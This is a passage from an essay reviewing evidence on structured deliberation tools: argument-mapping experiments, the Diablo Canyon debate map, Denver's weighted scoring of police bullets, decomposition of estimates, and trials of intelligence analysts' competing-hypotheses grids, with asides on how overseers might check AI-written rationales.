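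Klein, the political scientist Paolo Spada and Raffaele Calabretta of Italy's National Research Council recruited supporters through an online community called Insieme per il PD ("Together for the Democratic Party"). Participedia reports that 640 people enrolled. Their average age was 48, two thirds were men, and 58% had studied beyond high school, compared with 33% of Italians. The researchers randomly divided them into four demographically similar groups of 160. Two groups used a forum and two used the Deliberatorium, with screens designed to look alike.

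All four groups spent three weeks on the same questions, the main one being what electoral law Italy should adopt. Forum moderators only removed spam and abuse. Map moderators, who were graduate students experienced in argument mapping, also corrected labels and moved misplaced posts. If a post needed other changes, they wrote to its author and explained how to fix it.

Of the 640 people who enrolled, 373 logged in at least once and 194 wrote something. In a preliminary report, *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, Klein, Spada and Calabretta (2012) put the number involved at over 400. They knew of no earlier study that systematically compared large-scale argument mapping with an ordinary web forum.

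Participedia gives these results, drawing on a 2015 paper by the research team. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | Less than half the map's figure | More than twice the forum's figure |
| Hours of moderation | 3 | 42 |
| Hours to turn the posts into a map afterwards | 160 | None |
| Total hours | 163 | 42 |
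| Staff time per idea | 34 minutes | 32 minutes |

The team's later articles support the general pattern. In *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate*, Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2018) found more activity and more ideas in the forum than in the map. In *Reply structure and participation in online conversations enabled by argumentation platforms*, Quinto (2020) found more arguments per idea in the map and more redundant ideas in the forum.

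That redundancy makes the first two rows hard to interpret. Suppose three people propose the German electoral system and each proposal attracts one argument. A forum might contain three ideas with one argument each, while a map that merges duplicates contains one idea with three arguments. The map has three times as many arguments per idea, although people said the same things in both. Some of the difference between the formats could come from merging, depending on how the researchers treated duplicates when they turned the forum posts into a map.

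The forum may have produced more arguments in total. It had 3.7 times as many ideas, so the map would have needed 3.7 times as many arguments per idea to match the forum's total. The reported figure is "more than twice" as many, which could be above or below 3.7.

### Who saves the 121 hours

The map took 121 fewer staff hours than the forum, but that counts the 160 hours needed to turn the forum discussion into a map. A party that only wants to hear from its supporters could skip that step and run the forum with 3 hours of moderation, in which case the map would take 14 times as much staff time. Even with the 160 hours included, the two formats took almost the same staff time per idea, so the map took less time mainly because it contained fewer ideas. Those ideas did come with more arguments, which is useful to a reader who has to choose between them.

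There is also some reason for caution about the 160-hour figure, on which almost the whole saving depends. In his article on the Deliberatorium, Klein says that analysts at Intel spent "over 160 person-hours" summarising a company forum with 1,000 posts. The two forums could easily have taken about the same time to process, but somebody may also have carried the figure over from one project to the other.

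The map would probably take proportionally less time in a longer discussion, because most of the 42 hours were spent in the first week, while people were learning the format. But none of these totals include the time users spent finding the right place for their posts.

Iandoli and colleagues report that forum users rated the quality of their collaboration higher than map users did. However, map users looked at and rated one another's posts more, and made fewer "self-referential" arguments, which seem to be arguments that people attach to their own posts. Quinto adds that a few people dominated the forum, while the map had more replies between people in different clusters of users.

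The researchers had expected the extra work to drive map users away, but Participedia reports that they stayed as long as forum users. Calabretta (2014), in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, likewise found no significant difference in retention or activity. Iandoli and colleagues, however, found more activity on the forum. The findings may differ because activity was counted differently, since forum users wrote more and map users did more viewing and rating.

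Everyone in the experiment supported or at least sympathised with the same party and had volunteered to discuss electoral law for three weeks. People who dislike each other's politics might behave differently in either format.

### A larger trial, on rudeness

*The medium is the message* (Klein and Majdoubi, 2024) reports a later, larger experiment with a more mixed group. Klein and Majdoubi recruited more than 800 people, mostly from English-speaking countries, through social media advertisements and randomly assigned them to a forum or the Deliberatorium. For two weeks, both groups discussed the same eight *New York Times* articles, on subjects such as parents who hesitate to vaccinate their children and whether Islamic State members should be allowed to return to the West. There were no moderators this time, but over 80% of the Deliberatorium's users still followed the format correctly,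 helped by short on-screen prompts.

The researchers used Google's Perspective software to measure how toxic the posts were, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make others leave. Scores range from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The 812 posts in the map averaged 0.14 and the 915 forum posts averaged 0.19, an effect size of about 0.35. Posts scoring above 0.3 were half as common in the map as in the forum.

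Klein and Majdoubi explain this by what they call attention wars. In a busy forum, new posts quickly bury old ones, and an extreme post is more likely to get noticed. In a map, each point appears once, beside competing points, so people have less to gain from being extreme. The explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it against others. For example, people might be less inclined to insult each other simply because they are responding to a claim in a map rather than to a person in a forum.

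The statistics also look more certain than they are. The researchers calculated the odds of a chance result as if the 1,727 posts were independent, but they weren't, because one person can write many posts and one insult can provoke many more. The participants in each format seem to have shared one set of discussions, so a few quarrelsome people in the forum could account for much of the difference. The result would be more convincing if the researchers had split each format into ten separate groups and found the same difference in most of them. Klein also declares that he owns stock in a company that sells an earlier version of the software and is its chief scientist, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

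Neither the party experiment nor this trial measured whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. People can discuss a question politely and still agree on a false answer. The main question in the party experiment, which electoral law to choose, has no known right answer because it depends partly on how much one values stable governments or a choice of candidates. But it also involves factual and causal questions, such as how often a given system produces a majority. The researchers could have asked participants those questions before and after the discussion, much as the organisers of deliberative polls do.

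Research of this kind can measure accuracy. *Socially augmented argumentation tools* (Quinto, 2014) tested a "debate dashboard", which added feedback about participants and their interactions to an argument-mapping tool. People with the dashboard made more accurate individual decisions than people without it. Both groups seem to have used maps, however, so the result is stronger evidence about the feedback than about the maps.

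### Eight thousand hours on one power station

In these experiments, participants supplied the content for free and the staff only tidied it. A map meant to cover a whole public dispute needs researchers, who are expensive. The Society Library, an American nonprofit, mapped the dispute over closing Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Its head, Joyce, reports in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that the map contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from over 5,000 sources, including seismic safety hearings and activists' TikTok videos.

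The work took about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, at about 80 minutes per entry. The team stopped when the grant ran out, and the map is still unfinished.

AI systems have since made such maps much cheaper. Joyce writes that the Society Library now uses AI to build maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon one. At the old pace, a map that big would take about 80,000 hours, or 40 working years, which no small nonprofit could afford. Joyce gives no hours or budgets for the new maps, so it's hard to say how far the cost per entry has fallen. Klein and Majdoubi say that software can also find most duplicate posts automatically by comparing their meaning, a job that would otherwise fall to users and moderators.

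Checking hasn't become easier to the same extent, at least when people do it. If a person needed two minutes to compare an entry with its source, checking every entry in a map ten times the size of Diablo Canyon's would take nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. AI systems could do much of the checking too, but an overseer who doubts the system that wrote the map may have similar doubts about the system that checked it. If one system writes both the advice and the map, an objection it overlooked will probably be missing from both.

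### Maps that nobody reads whole

Reading the whole Diablo Canyon map would take 49 hours at half a minute per entry, and the Society Library doesn't expect anyone to do so. Joyce compares the map to a trial record, which is more useful to judges, appeal courts and students than to the two lawyers who argued the case. A city council member who has to vote tomorrow gets a short report or a model of the decision. The map is kept as a record of the inquiry, so anyone who doubts a statement in the report can trace it to its source.

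Joyce was replying to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander explains why he always turns down grant applications for projects like this. (Joyce had the AI system Claude rewrite the reply in Alexander's style.) Alexander's main objection is that real arguments almost never fit into boxes. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if it's true, one can't tell whether lockdowns were bad without knowing how large the harm was, what the benefits were and how to compare them. Someone who cares mainly about civil rights might reject the whole comparison. A map with a few boxes leaves all this out, and Alexander thinks that adding enough boxes to include it makes things harder.

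Joyce answers that a map should contain those further questions. Each gets its own entry, with its own evidence and objections, and an enormous map reflects the size of the dispute. This is a good reply to the charge that maps oversimplify, but it doesn't really answer Alexander's other complaint, that people often accept the same facts and weigh them differently. A map can have an entry saying that civil rights matter more than economic growth, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it.

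The case for unread maps also depends on somebody auditing them. A trial record helps catch mistakes partly because the losing side has a strong motive to look for them and pays a lawyer to do it. The city council member, who has only one evening and a summary, is trusting whoever wrote the summary unless somebody else has checked the map, just as the hospital's medical director trusts an AI system whose reasons she hasn't checked.

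Spot checks would help an auditor learn, with little effort, whether the map is sloppy. If 3% of the entries misreport their sources, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But the auditor can't find arguments that the map leaves out by sampling its entries, and will probably miss the one wrong entry on which the vote depends. An auditor with only a few hours would do better to pick out the cruxes in the summary and follow them back to their sources.

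## The Denver police bullet dispute

The Diablo Canyon map contained thousands of claims but left readers to weigh them. In Denver in the 1970s, two researchers tried a much smaller structure, consisting of three aims, a rating of each option on each aim, and a rule for adding up the ratings.

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they said often failed to stop a wounded person from shooting back. Their chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which supposedly flatten on impact, so they stop people more reliably and are less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow points caused far worse injuries and were really dum-dums, which were already outlawed. A proposed city law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have stopped the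 police from using them.

Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), thought the argument had gone wrong because each side was defending a bullet as a whole, which mixed up what a bullet does to a body with what a police bullet ought to do. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, says that the policymakers and the ballistics experts had each taken on the other's role and done it poorly.

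Hammond and Adelman gave the value cruxes to officials and citizens and the factual ones to ballistics experts. They asked the officials and citizens what a police bullet should achieve and how much each aim mattered. This produced three aims: stopping an attacker from returning fire, avoiding serious injury, and keeping bystanders safe. The experts then rated each bullet on each aim, but nobody asked them which bullet was best.

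### Three bullets and two sets of weights

A weighted sum puts the two kinds of judgment back together:

score of a bullet = Σ (weight of an aim × the bullet's rating on that aim)

Σ means you add up the results for all the aims. The weights, which add up to 1, show how much somebody cares about each aim.

Suppose experts rate three hypothetical bullets on stopping power, avoiding serious injury and bystander safety, each from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. The police give these aims weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, respectively. Their critics give them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

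| | Stopping power | Avoiding serious injury | Bystander safety | Score with police weights | Score with critics' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet A (now in use) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Bullet B (the police's choice) | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Bullet C | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

For example, the police's score for bullet B is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.8.

If the city considers only A and B, the police want B, their critics want A, and each side can accuse the other of not caring about people's lives. Once somebody adds C, both sides prefer it, although neither has changed its weights. The critics have no reason to return to A, because C is better than A on every aim. The police would prefer B to C only if they put more than about 82% of the weight on stopping power (splitting the rest equally). The exact weights therefore aren't a crux, and the two sides can stop arguing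 about them.

This works only if a bullet like C exists. Suppose the third bullet had rated 5, 3 and 4 instead. Each side would still prefer its original choice to this apparent compromise, which would score 4.4 with the police's weights and 3.7 with the critics'. The formula would then show that they disagree about values, which is useful to know but doesn't settle the dispute.

### The bullet Denver chose

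The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the three aims, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting them equally. Luckily, the highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. It was also less likely to injure than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

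The experts' ratings show why such a bullet could exist. The risks of serious injury and of harm to bystanders depended largely on how deeply a bullet penetrates, while stopping power depended largely on how wide a wound it makes on entry. A bullet that makes a wide, shallow wound can therefore do fairly well on all three aims. More stopping power didn't have to mean more harm, although both sides had been arguing as if it did.

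Giving the three aims equal weight favored avoiding harm over stopping power. The ratings for injury and bystander danger were almost perfectly correlated, so they counted nearly the same thing twice. About two thirds of the weight went to avoiding harm and one third to stopping power. If Hammond and Adelman had merged injury and bystander danger into a single harm aim, equal weighting would have given each side's main concern half. Deciding how to divide up the aims is therefore also partly a value judgment, and one that's easy to overlook.

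Dawes uses the case to argue that choosing the right things to measure matters more than getting the weights exactly right. If two people score the same options on two uncorrelated qualities, and each gives double weight to a different quality, their scores still have a correlation of 0.80. But as Dawes says, the weights generally matter this little only if the qualities aren't negatively correlated, and in political disputes they often are. If the two qualities have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two people's scores falls to 0.5. At −0.8, it falls to zero.

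The weights given to stopping power and harm mattered less in Denver because most bullets could be ruled out under any weighting. Dawes notes that all but eight were inferior to some other bullet on those two measures. A council that refused to discuss weights could still have discarded the rest and argued about those eight.

### One city and no comparison

The Denver case is weak evidence that structure improves judgment. It is a single dispute with no control group, so nobody knows what the council would have done without Hammond and Adelman. An ordinary consultant might have found the same answer without any weights, by searching a long list for a bullet that beat the standard one on every aim. In that case, the benefit came from looking at more bullets. The council may also have been tired of the argument and glad to have scientists end it.

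A better test was possible in principle, because police departments across the country were changing their ammunition at the time. Researchers could have offered the procedure to randomly chosen cities and compared them with the rest. The federal government was interested enough to pay for its own tests. The National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* describes a project, begun in 1973, in which an Army laboratory studied the effects of police bullets and modelled how they incapacitate people.

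Acceptance is also an incomplete measure of success. It matters in a democracy, but the parties could also have accepted a bullet that the experts had rated wrongly. Checking the ratings would have required counting how often people kept firing after being hit and how often bullets injured bystanders. One city's police probably shoot too few people for such counts to be informative.

Successful cases may also be easier to hear about than refusals. In the early 1980s, researchers offered similar help with values and trade-offs to a Denver air quality task force. The planning agency's staff turned it down because they thought it might prolong the process and take staff away from other work.

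### When splitting an estimate helps

Controlled experiments have tested one part of the procedure, breaking a hard judgment into easier ones. In these experiments, people estimate a number whose true value the researchers can look up.

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, and the other estimated the parts from which those quantities could be calculated. Splitting the problem improved the estimates, especially where people knew little about the subject. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) also found a benefit from splitting.

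MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, then reanalysed both studies to find out when splitting helps. They expected it to help with large, unfamiliar numbers, which people find hard to picture. On six such problems in the 1988 data, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 99 and split estimates by a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller numbers and more agreement, splitting made estimates slightly worse, with errors of a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.8.

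They tested the idea on 280 new people, randomly assigned to estimate directly or in parts. In this table, an error of 2 means a typical estimate was twice or half the right answer.

| Quantity | Right answer | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
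| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

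Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong call this roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they got that figure by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing one error by the other gives a typical improvement of about fourfold, though results varied widely. Estimates of car accidents became 50 times better, while those of *TV Guide*'s circulation became 1.4 times worse.

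With the small numbers, splitting made three of the four estimates worse. Only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly more than chance, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit. Splitting failed there because people found the parts as hard to estimate as the whole, and multiplying the parts multiplied the errors. One part was the US population, which they typically got wrong by a factor of about two. Two estimates that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, also warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

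MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend splitting an estimate only if the whole is large and very uncertain and the parts are easier to judge. An overseer could apply the same test of easier parts to an AI system's rationale. If a map breaks a familiar question into four unfamiliar ones, she may do better to answer the original question directly. Splitting is riskier when the parts are multiplied together, as in an estimate of the lives a sepsis alarm saves. Denver's formula adds its ratings instead, so a mistake in one affects the total only in proportion to that rating's weight.

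Splitting didn't improve calibration much either. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. For those who worked in parts, the figures were 33% and 9%, so they were slightly less overconfident but no more likely to get that close. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports a similar problem among advanced programming students estimating how long their own projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimated ranges, whether they estimated the whole project or its subtasks.

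### Values inside the ratings

Hammond and Adelman's division of labour assumes that experts can rate a bullet without making value judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid them. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

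The same problem arises in ballistics. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a bullet tends to pass through people. An expert who calls it safe may be risking a bystander's life, but calling it dangerous may deny the police a bullet that would save an officer. The council sees only the rating, not how the expert weighed these risks.

The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Pathologists checking rat livers for cancer, for instance, have to classify borderline slides. If they tend to call these cancerous, the chemical being tested looks more dangerous, and later calculations won't show why.

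Experts' judgments sometimes match their affiliations. *Subconscious value influences on science* describes the dispute over endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. Scientists affiliated with the chemical industry tend to doubt that low doses do significant harm, those affiliated with environmental organisations tend to think they do, and academics fall in between. The article attributes this at least partly to differences in values, which might come from hiring, colleagues or financial interests. A city that let one side choose the ballistics experts could have the same problem.

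Defenders of the separation reply that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that their job is to say how probable a hypothesis is, and that other people can decide whether this is probable enough to act on. Rudner had already considered this reply and thought it only moved the problem, because a scientist who says that a hypothesis is 90% probable has accepted a claim about its probability. Isaac Levi replied that deciding what to believe is different from deciding what to do, and that only the second requires value judgments of this kind. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Levi. Still, Dressel reports that many specialists now reject value-free science, either as impossible or as a bad ideal.

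Douglas and her fellow philosopher Elliott favour letting scientists use ethical and social values in drawing conclusions, provided they say which ones. *Rebuttal to Douglas and Elliott* objects that value-laden science leads to bias. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* favours openness, arguing that nobody can keep values out completely and that pretending otherwise may damage public trust. But experts can't disclose a leaning they haven't noticed.

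The practical case for dividing the labour doesn't require a perfect separation of facts from values. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, argue that only blatant value judgments need to be taken out of statements of fact. Values that all parties share can stay, and so can those too subtle to affect the decision. Hammond also continued to defend the separation. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, say that people often use science poorly in policy because they overlook the available methods for coping with uncertainty in scientists' judgments.

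Rudner's argument is strongest against verdicts such as "safe", which hide both the probability of harm and the amount of harm the expert considers acceptable. Denver defined stopping power as the probability that a person hit in the torso couldn't return fire, which left the council to judge how much harm was acceptable. An overseer can ask an AI system for a probability and a range for each aim instead of a recommendation, then weight the aims herself.

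She can also check whether an expert's hidden bias could change the choice. With the invented ratings above, bullet C's stopping power would have to fall from 7 to 5 for the police to like B as much. If experts chosen by the police and by their critics disagree by only one point, the council can choose C without finding out whose values affected the rating. If they disagree by three points, the council should ask both groups of experts how they classified the doubtful test results before it votes.

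## Competing-hypotheses grids in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts score rival explanations against evidence in a table similar to the one Denver used to score bullets against aims. Researchers have tested the analysts' table much more carefully. In one experiment, they randomly assigned working analysts to use the table or not on a problem with a known right answer.

Richards Heuer developed this method, known as the analysis of competing hypotheses, for especially difficult problems and published it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use such techniques, which had been optional.

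### Filling in the grid

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer complains that analysts usually pick the explanation they suspect and then check whether the evidence fits it. The evidence often does fit, but it would fit other explanations too. For example, a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide which illness the patient has.

In Heuer's method, an analyst first lists every reasonable explanation, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently. The analyst then lists the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but hasn't. The explanations go across the top of a grid and the evidence goes down the side. The analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and marks whether it is consistent with each explanation, then removes the items that fit all the explanations equally well.

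The analyst then reads down the columns and provisionally prefers the explanation with the least evidence *against* it. Heuer ignores how much evidence supports each explanation, because an analyst can list plenty for almost any reasonable one. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, reports how likely all the explanations are, and names future events that would change the ranking.

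Suppose a country has moved tanks to a neighbour's border. It may be holding an exercise, bluffing to win concessions or preparing to attack. In this invented grid, a plus means the evidence is consistent with the explanation and a minus means it is inconsistent. The percentages, which an ordinary grid leaves out, are the chances of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true.

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
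|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks are near the border | + (90%) | + (90%) | + (90%) |
| The army announced an exercise months ago | + (80%) | − (40%) | − (40%) |
| The army has sent blood supplies to the border | − (2%) | − (10%) | + (80%) |
| Diplomats' families are still in the neighbour's capital | + (90%) | + (90%) | − (40%) |
| Number of minuses | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The tanks fit all three explanations, so the analyst deletes that row. The exercise has the fewest minuses, so it ranks as the most likely explanation.

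### The same grid under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how evidence should change a probability. For each explanation, you multiply its starting probability by the chance of seeing each item if it were true:

probability of an explanation = (its starting probability × the chance of each item if it is true) ÷ (the sum of these products for all the explanations)

Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the items are independent once you know which explanation is true. The products for the last three items are 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0144 for the exercise, 0.036 for the bluff and 0.128 for the attack. If the three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of an attack is 72%, compared with 20% for a bluff and 8% for an exercise.

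The count went wrong because it gave every minus the same weight. An army about to attack is 40 times as likely to send blood to the border as one on exercise. The other two items each favour the exercise over the attack by a factor of only about two. Heuer allows a double minus for strong evidence, but a double minus for blood supplies under "exercise" would only produce a three-way tie.

The count also leaves out the starting probabilities, or base rates. Armies hold exercises much more often than they invade. If the analyst starts with 80% for an exercise, 15% for a bluff and 5% for an attack, Bayes' rule gives 49%, 23% and 27%. An exercise is again the most likely explanation, and it also ranked first in the count, but the probability of an attack has risen from 5% to 27%.

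Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) also point out, in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, that analysts may disagree about what deserves a double minus. Suppose five items count weakly against explanation A and three count more strongly against B. A gets five minuses. B gets six if an analyst doubles all three, five if the analyst doubles two, and three if the analyst doubles none. Three analysts who read the evidence the same way could therefore prefer A, call it a tie, or prefer B.

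Heuer knew that counting was crude. He called the result "only a rough ranking" and wrote that the analyst, not the grid, must make the decision. He also suggested putting a probability in each cell, which would supply most of the numbers that Bayes' rule needs, but he treated this as optional. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, criticises Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson for blaming analysts' failures on emotion and bias and overlooking errors of logic. The counting rule is a good example of such an error, since an unbiased analyst would still get the wrong answer by following it.

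### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months of experience on average. Half took a half-day course in the method and then used it on the test problem. The other half solved the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The problem concerned a man captured at random in an invented region with four tribes. The analysts had to give the probability that he belonged to each one. They knew the tribes' shares of the population and how common 12 attributes were in each tribe, such as being employed or speaking a certain language. They also knew which attributes the man had. Bayes' rule gives these answers:

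| Tribe | Share of population | Probability that the man belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The grid users' probabilities were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and the others' by 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers would have been wrong by 33 points, so neither group did well. Many analysts also gave four probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, as they should have. The totals averaged 177% with the grid and 154% without it.

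The grid did make analysts much better at one thing, rating which attributes were useful for identifying the tribe. Grid users' ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But grid users who rated the attributes well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than grid users who rated them poorly.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the same analysts' written work in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. Nine of the 25 grid users named the right tribe as the most likely, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Only three grid users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 in the other group. This omission matters a lot because someone who used all 12 attributes perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would narrowly have picked Acanda, the smallest tribe.

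Most grid users didn't follow the method fully. Only five counted just the evidence against each tribe, as the method requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Following the method wouldn't have fixed the poor results, though. If an analyst gave a tribe a minus for each attribute on which fewer than half its members would match the man, Acanda, Bango and Conda would tie with five minuses each. Dengo, which is actually the second most likely, would come last with seven.

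The experiment also provides little evidence about whether displaying information in a grid helps, because 16 of the 25 analysts in the other group drew a grid without being told to. It mainly compares Heuer's procedure with whatever analysts do by themselves.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues had more success correcting the analysts' answers arithmetically. They replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each one falls by five points. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. When the researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61% below the original. Averaging the answers of just three analysts produced most of the improvement from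 15 points to 9.

These gains are less impressive than they look. An analyst who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have been wrong by only about 13 points, and the typical analyst's error was still larger than that after correction without averaging. Correcting and averaging random answers also greatly reduces their error, because it pushes each answer towards 25%.

However, the average of all 50 analysts beat the 25% guess, and larger groups ranked the tribes more accurately, which didn't happen with random answers. The analysts evidently knew something about which tribes were likelier, and averaging cancelled out some of their individual mistakes. But this was only one problem with one set of right answers, so there is little reason to expect a 61% improvement elsewhere.

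A hospital committee could use the same arithmetic without any training, as long as its members give probabilities for a complete list of possible answers. But averaging works less well when people make the same mistakes. If all the members read the same AI system's rationale and miss the same error in it, their average will contain that error.

### Tests of confirmation bias

Heuer designed the grid mainly to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This bias also affects people checking AI answers. Early results were fairly encouraging. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a paper from 2000 in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found that the method had significant advantages over less formal ones. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Paul Lehner's team found that the method reduced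 bias among people with no experience of analysis. It didn't help experienced people, who were less biased to begin with.

Martha Whitesmith then tested the version that the British government teaches its analysts. In 2016 she gave 46 people the intelligence on Iraq's weapons in disguised form. Seven worked in British intelligence, and the rest were staff and students at King's College London. The method had no statistically significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias or were swayed by the order of the information. But by Whitesmith's figures, a study of this size has only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.5), so it could have missed some benefit.

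Larger studies have also found little benefit. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Some students learned about the method, and the rest received general information about biases. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no bias for the method to reduce. The students who learned the method also failed to apply it properly.

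Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an entry in an online library of thinking techniques, summarises several other experiments. In one from 2025, Jana Otzipka gave 222 law students an ambiguous murder case. They showed no confirmation bias either, but those who used the grid were more confident in their judgments of guilt. Since the case was ambiguous, the extra confidence was probably unjustified. Heuer, by contrast, had reported that analysts who use the method tend to become less sure of what they thought they knew.

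The latest test did find a bias, but using the grid made no significant difference to it. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as expert witnesses in a child abuse case and judge whether the child's statement was credible. They told participants that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Those hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those hired by the prosecution side. However, German courts already require expert witnesses to consider alternative explanations and try to refute them, so participants without a grid followed that standard too. The experiment therefore tested whether a grid adds anything to a similar but looser method, rather than to intuition.

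The grid's layout may matter. In a 2024 study of 161 people by Dhami and others, also summarised by Product on Purpose, the usual grid with explanations across the top didn't reduce confirmation bias, but a grid with explanations down the side did. This change is easy to make, but worth testing again before anyone relies on it.

Few participants in these experiments were professional analysts. Annotations on Hypothesis, a site where readers comment on articles, list six groups of participants from experiments published by 2021. Only 69 of these participants worked in intelligence or were experienced analysts, and 50 of those were in the tribe experiment.

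### The grid as a record

Defenders of the method also cite benefits other than accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that structured techniques force analysts to state their reasoning and examine alternatives. Heuer says that a grid leaves an audit trail, and that colleagues who disagree with a conclusion can use it to find exactly where they differ. In the border example, a colleague might disagree because they think armies often take blood supplies on exercise.

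But a record is useful to a reviewer only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. Dhami and colleagues found that nine of the 25 grid users reached a conclusion that didn't match their revised grid. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose notes were clear enough to check reached conclusions that matched their notes. Only one grid user applied the rating scale consistently. A reviewer could still spot a mismatch and ask about it, which is harder with a report that gives only the conclusion. The audit-trail argument depends on reviewers catching more mistakes when they have a grid, but none of these experiments tested whether they do.

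The other common defence is that the tribe problem was artificial. It supplied exact percentages, a complete list of explanations and a prisoner who had taken a truth serum, and analysts rarely have such information. Both articles on the experiment reply that real problems are harder, and that there is no reason to expect a method that fails on easy problems to work on harder ones. This is a good reply about combining evidence, because vaguer evidence doesn't make all minuses equally important.

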